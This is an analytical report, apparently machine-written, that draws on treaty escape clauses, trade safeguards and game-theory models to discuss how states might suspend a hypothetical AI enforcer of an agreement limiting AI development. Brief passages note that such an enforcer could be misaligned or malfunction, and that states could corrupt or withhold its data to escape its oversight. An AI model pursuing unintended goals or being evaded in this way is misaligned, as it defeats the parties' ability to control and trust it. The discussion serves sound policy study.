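# Treaty Escape Clauses as a Model for Suspending an AI Enforcer

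## Escape clauses and AI enforcers: the basic ideas

An escape clause is a treaty provision that lets a party temporarily depart from an obligation, under stated conditions, without breaching or leaving the treaty. Governments cannot foresee all future circumstances when they sign a treaty, and a state in serious trouble may break an obligation if the treaty gives it no flexibility. Escape clauses are best known from trade agreements, but they are more common in human-rights treaties. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) reports them in 24 percent of human-rights agreements and 5.4 percent of economic ones, based on a random sample of 149 international agreements.

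Researchers have begun to sketch agreements between states to limit the development of AI, and an AI system might do some of the policing. An AI enforcer is an AI system that states have authorised to monitor compliance with their agreement and apply agreed consequences to violators. None exists yet, but if states ever build one, they will want to be able to stop it when it goes wrong while keeping their agreement in force. Escape clauses might serve as a model because states have long used them to try to provide for interruptions in advance.

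### Four ways of not performing a treaty

Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty behind today's trade rules, contains a typical escape clause. For example, if a surge of imports seriously injures a country's steelmakers, the government may temporarily restrict steel imports. Trade lawyers call this a safeguard measure. The human-rights equivalent is a derogation, a declared, temporary suspension of certain obligations in a public emergency. In both cases the obligation still exists, and the state must resume complying with it when the suspension ends.

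A general exception limits what an obligation covers and has no such return built in. GATT Article XX permits trade restrictions necessary to protect human life or health, so a government can ban a toxic product under it without an emergency and keep the ban permanently.

Withdrawal means leaving a treaty altogether. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, the 1997 treaty against landmines. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Other parties do not always accept a withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

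Plain breach is non-performance without a legal basis. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary halted its part of the work in May 1989, after intense domestic criticism, and abandoned the works at Nagymaros that October. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held by fourteen votes to one, in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, that Hungary had no right to do so.

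### What the law allows when a treaty has no clause

Many treaties contain no escape clause. For these, general international law provides a few default grounds for suspension, most of them in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 42 of the Convention, a state may suspend a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or under the Convention itself.

The simplest default is consent. Under Article 57 the parties may suspend a treaty at any time if all of them agree.

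Article 60 deals with material breach, which means either an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may then suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with more than two parties, the others may suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend it between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend it for itself only where one party's breach radically changes everybody's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example of treaties where this can happen, and an agreement to limit AI would probably be another.

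Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the parties' remaining obligations. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. The Geneva law professor Robert Kolb observes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that no international tribunal has found these conditions met since the Convention entered into force. For an AI agreement, Finke suggests that the article might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking those inside it. But negotiators would very likely foresee that change, so it would not count.

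The last default comes from the law of state responsibility, the rules on what follows when a state breaks an obligation. A state may plead necessity if breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, and the plea fails if the state contributed to the peril. Necessity excuses the breach but does not end the treaty. The International Court of Justice has said that a treaty may be "dormant" while the necessity lasts, but that the duty to comply revives as soon as it ends.

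Hungary tried nearly all of this, pleading necessity, impossibility of performance, changed circumstances and a material breach by Czechoslovakia. The Court rejected each plea as a ground for ending the treaty. It found that the political upheaval of 1989 was not closely enough tied to a treaty about electricity, floods and shipping. Advances in environmental knowledge were not wholly unforeseen, and the treaty had articles to accommodate them. The breach claim failed because Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only in October 1992, when it diverted the river into a canal on its own side, five months after Hungary had announced termination on six days' notice. The diversion could not be justified as a countermeasure, because it took between 80 and 90 percent of the water and was therefore disproportionate. The Court ruled that both sides had acted unlawfully, that the treaty was still in force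 and that the parties had to negotiate. The ruling came more than eight years after work first stopped. By then Czechoslovakia had dammed the river, and the joint project could no longer be resumed as planned.

Ukraine is a more recent test. It is a party to the mine ban and Russia is not, and Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in its war on Ukraine. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports the ministry's argument that nobody could have foreseen the current circumstances when Ukraine joined, and that the ban now restricts its right of self-defence. If a state is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. So in July 2025 Ukraine announced a suspension instead, although the convention has no suspension clause. The law behind the suspension cites Article 62. According to Human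 Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), the government introduced, adopted and signed it within days.

Kolb, writing for the Lieber Institute, finds very little legal basis for Ukraine to suspend the treaty. The other parties had not consented, and Russia could not commit a material breach of a treaty it had never joined. Compliance was still possible, though it put Ukraine at a disadvantage. An old argument holds that a state which may leave a treaty may also pause it. Kolb allows this argument, but the pause would then be subject to the conditions on leaving and would have to wait until the war ended. The remaining ground is changed circumstances, which Kolb considers arguable but quite uncertain. A state relying on it must also notify the other parties and normally give them at least three months to object.

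Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* records that the other parties met in Geneva in December 2025 and concluded that the convention does not permit suspension and still binds Ukraine. Ukraine maintains its position. This is an odd result, because five states at peace could leave the ban entirely while the one under attack could not lawfully pause it. Even so, the drafters may have been right not to add an escape clause. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, argues that a wartime pause would let states drop their obligations just when civilians most need protection. A ban on a weapon of war would also achieve little if it lapsed during wars.

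### The six parts of a clause

Escape clauses vary considerably in wording, but the important features of each can be identified by asking six questions. The same questions apply to the plea of necessity, which is not a clause in any treaty but illustrates how to use them.

| Part | Question | Answer under the plea of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What must exist before a party may use the clause? | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, with no other way to meet it |
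| Who judges it | Who decides whether the trigger exists? | Not the invoking state alone; a court may decide, if it has jurisdiction |
| Price | What must the party give up or suffer? | Nothing fixed in advance; compensation remains an open question |
| Protected core | Which obligations stay in force throughout? | Rules from which no state may ever depart, and obligations that themselves exclude the plea |
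| Time limit | How long may the departure last? | As long as the peril, with no set date |
| Return to normal | How does the obligation resume? | It revives as soon as the peril ends |

An escape clause is self-judging if the invoking state alone decides whether the trigger exists. A state that invokes a clause may have to compensate the other parties, face retaliation from them, or forfeit a deposit.

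The default rules are weakest on the last two parts. The Vienna Convention sets no general time limit on suspensions and appoints nobody to declare an emergency over, though it does bar the parties from acts during a suspension that would obstruct the treaty's resumption.

### Why states might want an AI enforcer, and might want to stop it

Suppose two rival states agree to cap the computing power each uses to train AI. Each fears that the other will break the cap first and gain a lead. Critics expect such agreements to collapse for this reason. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement that rests on verification alone could become unstable and dangerous if key states came to see sudden defection as plausible. Verification will also face heavy pressure. The threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements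 About AI Development* (2025) includes states that spend billions of dollars to defeat it.

Each side lacks a credible commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and lists AI agents among the possible commitment devices. In the illustration, both states would give an AI enforcer access to meters on their chips and the power to shut down the chips of whichever side exceeded the cap. Neither would then have to rely on the other's word.

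A simpler automated enforcer, such as a program on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls), could pay out a penalty whenever a state violates a treaty, but somebody still has to tell the program that a violation has occurred. *Smart treaties* (2025) points out that neither party can be trusted to do that, and that enforcement is no longer automatic if a human third party does it. Using sensors would still require trusting whoever runs them. An AI enforcer is appealing because it would judge violations itself, without a human referee. Enforcement would then depend on whether the AI system is sound, and there would still be the worry about who has access to the machine.

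Some doubt that states would need an enforcer at all. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build AI that far exceeds human abilities is so dangerous to everyone that no rational state would want to race if it had even limited trust that others were holding back. Fear of the race might then be enough to restrain states without an enforcer. That may be right where leaders share the same view of the danger, but an enforcer is most useful where they don't, or where each doubts that the other does.

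The reasons for wanting a way to stop the enforcer are just as strong. It may malfunction, for instance by treating a faulty meter reading as a violation. It may also be misaligned and pursue something other than what its makers intended. Human enforcers punish by mistake too. In the volume that Koremenos and colleagues summarise, James Morrow finds that treaties on prisoners of war need some slack because violations on a battlefield are hard to establish; if every perceived violation drew a response, feuds would never stop. An automatic enforcer without slack would reproduce that problem, only faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns that commitments made through AI can backfire by "preventing recourse in high-stakes scenarios". Better engineering may shrink these risks, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes making a powerful AI state's promise of restraint believable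 as an open research problem that overlaps with alignment.

An enforcer that either state can easily stop deters little, because a state that plans to cheat will stop it first. But making the enforcer impossible to stop would also leave no way to correct it.

The severity of the dilemma depends on breakout time, which is how long a party needs after enforcement stops to gain an irreversible advantage. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, a figure Finke uses to set a notice period for withdrawal. If a cheat would have to build a data centre first, a two-week halt in enforcement does the other side little harm. If the chips are already in place and only the enforcer limits their use, two weeks might be enough to gain that advantage. A dispute that lasted as long as the Danube one would end far too late in either case.

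### Suspending an obligation and suspending an enforcer

Most escape clauses respond to a problem in the state that invokes them, such as steelmakers closing, a currency collapsing or a rebellion breaking out. The clause loosens that state's obligation while the rest of the treaty stays in force. Enforcer suspension responds to a fault in the AI enforcer instead. It temporarily stops some or all of the enforcer's powers while the parties' obligations continue. In the illustration, both states would still owe each other the cap on computing power after the shutdown, but the AI would no longer enforce it.

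A government that invokes an escape clause to restrict steel imports gets relief for itself, and its trading partners can watch how it uses that relief. Fully suspending an AI enforcer, however, frees every party from oversight at once, so it can also benefit a party whose violation the enforcer was about to expose.

It also changes the effect of charging states to use an escape clause. There is a good case for charging a government that restricts imports, because it shifts its troubles on to others. But a state that reports a real fault in a shared enforcer helps the others, and a charge might discourage it from reporting. A state that invents a fault to hide a violation should face a heavy charge, though real and invented faults may look the same when the request is made.

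The default rules fit this situation badly because they were designed for the conduct of states and for treaties as a whole. The nearest match is Article 61 of the Vienna Convention, on impossibility of performance, if a broken enforcer counts as an object indispensable to carrying out the treaty. But suspension on that ground would also release the parties from the cap, which they want to keep. Article 44 lets a state drop particular clauses only if they were not an essential basis of the others' consent, and the enforcer may well have been the reason the others signed. Under Article 57, the parties can agree to stop the enforcer and keep the cap, but all of them must consent, and a state that benefits from the enforcer's error can refuse.

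## Why an agreement may last longer with an escape clause

The usual argument for an escape clause is that a government under enough pressure at home will stop complying anyway, and a treaty without a clause then breaks. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has run the GATT system since 1995, often faces this problem in negotiations. According to the WTO's *Trade policy commitments and contingency measures* (2009), too much flexibility may undermine the value of commitments, while too little may make the rules politically unsustainable.

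In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model this argument mathematically and conclude that an agreement lasts longer with an escape clause, provided that using the clause carries a penalty. The model concerns tariffs, but much of its logic applies to any agreement in which each side is tempted to cheat.

### Cooperation without a clause

In every period, two governments that trade with each other each decide whether to keep their trade barriers at the agreed low level or raise them. Raising barriers helps a government's own firms and hurts its partner's. A government does best when it alone raises barriers (a payoff of D) and next best when both keep them low (P). It does worse when both raise them (N), and worst when only its partner does (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma because each government gains by raising barriers whatever the other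 does, yet both do better when neither raises them than when both do.

Political pressure changes from one period to the next. A surge of cheap imports or a change in how firms fund election campaigns can make demands for protection much harder to refuse. Rosendorff and Milner treat this pressure as a random shock. Each government knows its own current shock but not its partner's, and it cannot predict future shocks to either side. The shock determines the temptation, B, which is what a government would gain in that period by defecting while its partner cooperates (D minus P).

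No court can force either government to comply, so only the fear of losing the agreement holds them to it. The harshest form of this threat is the "grim trigger", under which each side cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. A defector gains B once and loses P − N in every later period. Governments also care less about later payoffs than about present ones. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff keeps of its value when it comes one period later. The future losses then add up to (P − N) × δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation survives every shock only if this sum exceeds the largest temptation that can arise, max B. Rearranging gives the condition:

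δ > max B / (P − N + max B)

Whether the condition holds depends entirely on the worst case. A government may be willing to comply in ninety-nine periods out of a hundred, but if it would gain more by defecting in the hundredth than the agreement's whole future value, it will defect and the punishment will never end. The political scientist Robert Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", because the leaders would have preferred to keep the agreement.

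One remedy is to punish less. George Downs and David Rocke had already studied agreements in which punishment stops after a limited number of periods, so that a single lapse does not end the agreement. But a shorter punishment also deters less, so the parties have to settle for less cooperation. Another remedy is to let the agreed tariff change with events. VoxEU, an economics website, describes models in which an agreement survives only if tariffs rise when a shock increases trade. That works for shocks that everyone can observe, such as a jump in imports, but pressure inside a government is much harder for outsiders to measure.

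### Escape at a price

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, each government has a third option. It may raise its trade barriers for one period if it accepts a loss, k, that the parties agreed on beforehand. The partner tolerates this, and both sides then carry on as before. Under GATT, the loss traditionally came from compensating the exporting country, for example by lowering barriers on other goods, or from equivalent retaliation by that country. In the model, the partner receives nothing.

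If the temptation to raise barriers is smaller than k, the price of using the escape clause, the government complies. If the temptation is larger, the government raises its barriers, either by escaping or by defecting outright. It gains B in both cases, but it pays k if it escapes and forfeits the agreement's future value if it defects. The choice between the two therefore doesn't depend on the size of the shock, and the government escapes as long as k is no greater than the agreement's future value. The highest price at which this holds is the ceiling, K. With a price below K, an agreement can survive a temptation far greater than its own value, which it could not do with the grim trigger alone.

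The price can be no higher than K, because otherwise a government hit by a large shock will defect rather than use the clause. If the price is very low, however, governments escape over minor problems, and each often keeps its barriers low while its partner does not. This makes the agreement less valuable, which in turn lowers K. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical governments would choose the price that makes the agreement most valuable to them both, or K if that price is higher than K.

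The institution that runs the agreement needs very little power. It must verify that a government using the escape clause has paid, and tell the other parties, because an escape without payment is a defection. It does not have to force the government to pay, because the agreement is worth more to the government than k. It also does not have to judge whether the emergency was real, because a government under little pressure would not find the escape worth the price.

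Some evidence suggests that the prospect of having to compensate other countries discourages use of an escape clause. American firms that want protection from imports can petition under the US escape clause, which exposes the country to demands for compensation. They can also file under antidumping or countervailing-duty laws, which target unfairly low prices and foreign subsidies and require no compensation. Escape-clause filings never averaged more than eleven a year, while the other two types together reached an average of ninety-two a year in the early 1980s. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa, who compiled these figures, attribute the gap to the lower success rate of escape-clause petitions. Rosendorff and Milner reply that the success rate is low because granting such petitions is more burdensome for the government. The filing figures alone are not enough to determine which explanation is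 right.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and each party gains 4 per period from mutual cooperation (P − N = 4). In any period, a party's temptation is 2 with probability 0.70, 10 with probability 0.25 and 30 with probability 0.05. If a party escapes, its partner loses 11 when the temptation is 10 and 32 when it is 30. For simplicity, the example ignores periods in which both parties escape.

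Without a clause, the future is worth at most 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16. This is less than the temptation of 30, so the largest shock ends the agreement. By the formula above, the agreement would survive that shock only if the discount factor exceeded 30/34, or about 0.88. The chance that at least one party draws the largest shock in a given period is just under 10 percent, so the agreement lasts about ten periods on average.

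With an escape clause priced at 12, the parties escape only when the temptation is 30. Each still gets 4 per period from cooperation. Its own escapes add 0.05 × (30 − 12) = 0.9 on average, and its partner's escapes take away 0.05 × 32 = 1.6. That leaves 3.3 per period, which makes the future worth 3.3 × 4 = 13.2. A party that defected instead of escaping would save 12 but lose 13.2, so it pays the price and the agreement survives. The ceiling on the price, K, is slightly lower than 13.2, because a higher price makes a party's own escapes less valuable. At a price of exactly 13, the future is also worth 13, so K is 13.

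If the price is only 8, the middle shock also leads to escape. A party's own escapes now add 0.05 × 22 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.6 per period, but its partner's escapes take away 0.05 × 32 + 0.25 × 11 = 4.35. The agreement then yields 1.25 per period, and its future is worth 5. A party won't pay 8 to preserve a future worth 5, so the first party with a reason to escape defects instead.

| Price of escape | Temptations that exceed the price | Worth of the future if parties pay | Outcome |
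|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30 | 12.8 | The largest shock ends the agreement |
| 12 | 30 | 13.2 | The agreement survives; each party escapes in 5 percent of periods |
| 8 | 10 and 30 | 5.0 | The middle shock is enough to end the agreement |
| 6 | 10 and 30 | 7.4 | The agreement survives; each party escapes in 30 percent of periods |

In the last row, lowering the price from 8 to 6 makes the clause workable again, because parties will pay 6 to keep a future worth 7.4. But at least one of them is then out of compliance in about half of all periods. The best price in this example is just above 10, which is enough to stop parties from escaping over the middle shock, and raising it further brings no benefit.

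The clause also benefits the parties. With a clause priced at 12, the agreement is worth 16.5 more to each of them at the outset than no agreement. Without a clause, it is worth about 14 more, even counting what a party might gain in the period when it defects.

An agreement with an escape clause might last indefinitely, though, while constraining governments very little. Rosendorff and Milner find that a suitable clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, but they count escaping and accepting the penalty as cooperation. Governments that care very little about the future will accept only a small penalty, so the penalty has to be set low, and they will escape much of the time.

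Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. James Fearon had pointed out that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time, and a clause should soften the bargaining by making the terms less permanent. This is plausible, but the model does not really test it, because its two governments are identical and have nothing to haggle over. The proof shows only that agreements with a clause are sustainable over a wider range of discount factors.

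### Limiting use and checking claims

There are ways to discourage false claims of an emergency besides penalizing use of the escape clause. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, also assume that only a government itself knows how much political pressure it faces. In their model, an agreement caps each country's tariff, and an escape clause adds a higher cap for exceptional times. They prove that the clause is worthless if a government loses nothing by using it. Any government that wanted a tariff above the lower cap would claim an emergency, so only the higher cap would matter.

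One solution is for the escaping government to pay its partner. If the payment rises with the tariff in the right way, and the governments are patient enough, they can reach the tariffs that are best for them jointly. This is better than the penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model in one respect, because the money goes to the party the escape harms.

Bagwell and Staiger also study a rule that requires no compensation but bars a government that uses the clause in one period from using it in the next. A government that uses it for a minor problem therefore can't use it if a major one follows in the next period. Patient governments can sustain this rule. It also does better than the best single cap, at least when the two caps are close together and every level of pressure within the possible range is equally likely. Similarly, under WTO rules, a country that protects an industry with a safeguard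 measure for some number of years must then wait equally long before doing so again. The WTO also waives compensation for the first three years of a safeguard measure that meets certain conditions. Bagwell and Staiger suggest that the waiting rule may partly replace compensation, but they are cautious about dropping it.

Limiting use of the escape clause has some appeal for suspending an AI enforcer, because states would not have to pay a fine for reporting a real fault. But Bagwell and Staiger assume that each period's pressure is independent of the last, and machine faults often persist. An enforcer that misreads a certain type of chip will probably keep misreading it until somebody fixes the problem, and a ban on consecutive suspensions would force the parties to switch it back on before then.

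The alternative is to check whether the emergency is real. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) assumes that a government can prove how much pressure it faces only by paying for an investigation. The government may set any tariff below its cap without explanation. To exceed the cap, it must go through the investigation, after which it may impose the tariff that is best for both countries given the pressure it has proved. In the best agreement of this kind, a government may use the procedure only when the joint benefit covers the cost of the investigation. The government would like to use it more often because it ignores the harm to its partner. Beshkar and Bond compare this limit to the WTO's requirement that an industry suffer "serious" injury before a government can protect it.

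The most useful result for other treaties is that caps can be tighter when emergencies are easier to verify. When an emergency is hard to prove, negotiators have to set the caps high enough to leave room for ordinary political trouble. Easier verification lets them lower the caps and leave the difficult cases to investigation. In an AI agreement, good records of what the enforcer did and why might likewise let the parties agree to strict limits on suspension without fearing that they would be stuck with a malfunctioning enforcer.

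Beshkar and Bond also predict that countries with more power over world prices will have tighter caps and use escape clauses more, because their tariffs do more damage to others. They tested this on detailed product categories in 114 countries from 1996 to 2009, using two measures of market power. The probability that a country had kept its tariff below the cap at some point was 14 to 30 percentage points lower in categories at the 95th percentile of market power than in those at the 5th. The probability that it had used a safeguard rose from 0.2 to 0.7 percent on one measure and from 0.05 to 1 percent on the other.

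These results fit the prediction about market power, but they do not test the one about verification, because the data do not directly measure how hard it is to prove an emergency. They also show that governments rarely use the formal procedure. In 2007, 54 percent of product lines had tariffs below their caps, whereas safeguard cases between 1995 and 2010 affected only about 0.4 percent of lines. Most of the trade system's flexibility evidently comes from the room governments have to raise tariffs without exceeding their caps.

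Whether to charge for using an escape clause or investigate each use depends on what the institution can do. It is easy to check that a user has paid, but the charge falls on honest and dishonest users alike. An investigation can tell them apart if both sides trust the investigator, which is a strong argument for using investigations with an AI enforcer. Trade investigations are usually slow and costly, but an investigation of an AI enforcer would have to be quick because a malfunctioning enforcer could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

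### Whether flexible agreements go deeper

If the theory is right, governments that have a way out should be willing to promise more. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested this in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* using antidumping, which they regard as the trade system's chief source of flexibility. WTO rules allow a country to put extra duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices, but its government needs a domestic antidumping mechanism to do so. Kucik and Reinhardt could therefore compare states with and without one.

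Simply comparing states with and without an antidumping mechanism would be misleading, because the influence could run in both directions. Kucik and Reinhardt find that joining the WTO itself makes a state more likely to adopt such a mechanism. States that join may also differ from those that stay out in ways that affect their tariffs. When Kucik and Reinhardt modelled these processes explicitly, they found that states with an antidumping mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter caps on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

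These results are good evidence that flexibility encourages governments to commit themselves, but weaker evidence for Rosendorff and Milner's model as a whole. Kucik and Reinhardt measured whether states joined and how much they promised, not how long their agreements lasted. A country that uses antidumping duties also owes its partners no compensation, so the results do not show that flexibility works because using it carries a penalty. Beshkar and Bond regard the results as consistent with their own theory, on the assumption that having an antidumping law makes it easier to prove an emergency.

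### The assumptions that matter most

Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties have often lacked escape clauses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, both between the United States and the Soviet Union, had none, although arms control treaties often allow withdrawal after notice. They attribute this lack to voters and interest groups putting less pressure on governments over missiles than over imports, so that leaders need a way out less.

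A simpler reason may be that in the model every period starts afresh, so a party that suffers from its partner's escape is no weaker in the next round. This is roughly true of a tariff that lasts a year or two, but much less true of a year of unrestricted missile building. It would not be true of an AI agreement with a short breakout time. If one period without limits gives a state an irreversible lead, it has no reason to pay any price to preserve the agreement.

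The assumption that the parties are identical also matters a great deal. Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge that a country able to absorb shocks would want a high price, while one that gives in easily to special interests would want a low one, and leave the negotiation between them to later research. Unequal parties may also have different ceilings. Suppose one party in the illustration gains only 2 per period from cooperation instead of 4, perhaps because it expects to do fairly well without the agreement. At a price of 12, its future is then worth 5.2, so it will defect at the first large shock even though its partner would have paid. A state that is ahead in AI might well be in this position.

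The partner of a government that uses the escape clause must also be able to verify that the government has made the required sacrifice. If a government can fake the sacrifice, its partner cannot distinguish an escape from a defection and has to choose between punishing an honest party and tolerating a dishonest one. A forfeited deposit held by a third party would be easy to check, whereas a promise to slow down secret research would not. Governments must also keep the requirement in practice, and the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc finds that they largely abandoned it under GATT.

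Finally, the model assumes that parties do not cause their own emergencies. This is doubtful even in trade, since firms that know relief is available have more reason to lobby for it. The clause itself can also cause the emergency, as when investors sell a currency because they expect its government to use the clause to leave a fixed exchange rate. The danger is more direct with an AI enforcer, because a state that supplies some of the enforcer's data could corrupt it, wait for the enforcer to make a mistake and then cite the mistake as grounds for suspension. A penalty for using the clause might deter this, but it would have to exceed the state's gain from a period without enforcement and still be low enough that a state with a genuine complaint would accept it.

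## Import safeguards under GATT Article XIX

Governments have used Article XIX for more than seventy years, so its record is a good test of the theory of escape clauses. The United States proposed the article and modelled it on an escape clause in its 1942 trade agreement with Mexico, according to the WTO's index of how governments have interpreted it, *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*. Governments used the article sparingly between 1947 and 1994. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, counts 150 cases in that period that led to protection. Australia, Canada, the United States and the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, account for 111 of them.

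### What the article requires

A government can invoke Article XIX when imports of a product rise because of both a trade commitment it has made, usually a cap on a tariff, and a development it did not foresee. The rise must also cause or threaten "serious injury" to domestic producers of similar or competing goods. The drafters left "serious injury" undefined. They agreed that imports could count as rising if they grew only relative to domestic production, so a steady flow of imports might qualify if local output fell.

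The importing government is the first to judge whether these conditions have been met. It must notify the other parties and consult the main exporting countries, but it doesn't need their permission. In "critical circumstances" it may act first and consult immediately afterwards, and many governments did.

A country that restricts imports under Article XIX must compensate exporting countries or risk retaliation. If the two sides cannot agree on compensation, an exporting country may withdraw "substantially equivalent" trade concessions after thirty days' notice, unless the GATT members as a body disapprove. They never disapproved, but governments often disagreed about what was equivalent. In 1985 the European Community put its losses from Canadian restrictions on footwear at 58 million Canadian dollars and proposed to ban Canadian footwear for a year, but Canada did not accept the figure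 or the ban.

The protected core has two elements. The government may suspend its obligations only for the product in question, and it must treat all foreign suppliers of that product alike. The second element appears in a note that negotiators in Havana wrote to the charter of a planned International Trade Organization, rather than in the text of Article XIX. The organization never came into being and the note never became part of GATT, but most governments regarded equal treatment as binding.

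Article XIX sets no fixed time limit. A government may act "for such time as may be necessary" to prevent or remedy the injury. At a preparatory conference in London in 1946, one participant said that an emergency would generally be short but did not have to be. Australia restricted footwear imports from the mid-1970s until the end of 1981.

In 1952, a GATT working party rejected a proposal to record safeguard actions in the same documents as permanent tariff changes. Its members thought this would make a safeguard look irrevocable and the old tariff hard to restore. The original commitment therefore stayed on record while a safeguard was in force.

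### The fur felt hats case

Only one GATT ruling examined the trigger closely. The United States lowered its tariff on women's fur felt hats and hat bodies in 1947. Fashion then moved towards special finishes such as velour, imports rose quickly, and the United States withdrew the concession. Czechoslovakia complained, and a working party of GATT members reported in 1951.

All members of the working party except the United States agreed to define "unforeseen developments" as events after the tariff negotiation that the importing country's negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee. A change in hat fashions did not itself qualify, since fashions always change. But the working party accepted that American negotiators could not have foreseen how far this change would go or how badly it would hurt domestic producers, so the United States met the requirement.

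The evidence of serious injury was less clear. Imports had grown rapidly while American production fell or stood still, but the working party considered the data inconclusive. It gave the United States "the benefit of any reasonable doubt" and concluded that Czechoslovakia had not disproved the injury. The members also saw no way to calculate in advance how high the new duty had to be. They asked the United States to keep the matter under review and to restore the concession, wholly or partly, once the industry could compete without the higher duty.

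This standard was lenient, but it did not make the clause self-judging, because a complaining country could still try to show that there was no emergency. However, that country had to prove its case with less information than the government it was accusing, and the working party admitted that it could not question witnesses from the hat-making towns as American officials could. Similar leniency towards a state that wants to suspend an AI enforcer would be risky if that state also controlled the evidence that the enforcer was faulty.

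No later GATT ruling dealt with the requirement of unforeseen developments, and governments gradually forgot it. The US Trade Act of 1974, for example, requires only that increased imports be a substantial cause of serious injury or the threat of it.

### The decline of compensation

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government must give something up to use an escape clause. Krzysztof Pelc's *Seeking Escape* (2009) examined the GATT archives and found that compensation was common only in the 1950s. Checks on whether the emergency was real then replaced it as the way to discourage abuse.

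The GATT secretariat's figures show the decline in compensation coming slightly later. By 1987 the secretariat had found 20 cases in which governments agreed on compensation or offered it. Ten were in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s, one in the 1970s and one in the 1980s. Retaliation became more common as compensation declined.

One reason for the decline is that, as Bown notes, the two sides often struggled to find another product on which both wanted lower barriers. Retaliation was not an easy substitute, because it also disrupts trade and a small country can do little harm to a large one. In 1984 the chairman of the GATT Council reported that governments recognised this inequality. Retaliation could also come late. In 1982 the EEC announced retaliation against Australia for restrictions that had begun seven years earlier, and Australia objected that its footwear restrictions had already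 expired.

Pelc's finding weakens the case for relying on compensation to limit use of the clause, but checks under GATT were also weak. After the hats case, international review of the trigger almost disappeared, leaving national authorities to examine claims from their own industries. According to the theory, governments should have used the clause constantly during the several decades when it had neither regular compensation nor strict outside review. They did not, because they had found an easier way to get the same protection.

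### Export restraints outside the clause

A safeguard had to cover every supplier, so a government troubled by imports from one country would also have to restrict imports from its other trading partners, any of which could then demand compensation. It was simpler to ask the one exporter to limit its own sales. Trade officials called this arrangement a "voluntary export restraint" and grouped it with similar deals as "grey-area measures".

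In 1977 or early 1978, the EEC invoked Article XIX to restrict imports of black-and-white television sets into the United Kingdom from South Korea alone. At a GATT Council meeting in March 1978, many governments objected that a safeguard could not single out one country. The secretariat described the EEC's measure as the only case in GATT's history of a government openly using Article XIX against a single supplier. The objectors successfully defended the rule, and the EEC withdrew the measure in 1979, but it had first reached an export restraint arrangement that continued the discrimination.

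Exporters accepted such arrangements partly because they could profit from them. Suppose a country imports 100,000 televisions a year at $200 each. A $40 tariff raises the price to $240, cuts imports to 80,000 and earns the importing government $3.2 million. If the exporters instead agree to ship only 80,000 sets, the price also rises to $240, but they keep the $3.2 million, which economists call a quota rent. Bown argues that such a restraint could serve as compensation and might do less economic damage than retaliation. Some of the compensation missing from GATT's records may therefore have gone to exporters as quota rents.

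The consumers who paid the higher price had no standing at GATT. *The Persistent Puzzles of Safeguards* (Sykes, 2004) points out that there might be nobody left with both a reason and a right to complain. GATT's Director-General wrote in 1984 that such restraints clearly broke the rules and were "outside" GATT only because governments did not bring them there for examination.

In October 1961 the main trading countries adopted a separate, formal twelve-month scheme for managing sudden increases in cotton textile imports. A five-year arrangement replaced it and lasted, with extensions, until the end of 1973. Another arrangement, which also covered wool and man-made fibres, then ran until the end of 1994, 33 years after the original emergency scheme began.

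The same thing could happen to an AI enforcer with a strict suspension clause. Two states inconvenienced by its findings could privately agree to give it less data or delay repairs to its meters, and neither would have a reason to report the other. The other parties to the agreement might not find out until the enforcer had missed something serious. Any test of whether an enforcer has been suspended would therefore have to cover both what it can still do and what states have formally declared.

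### What changed in 1995

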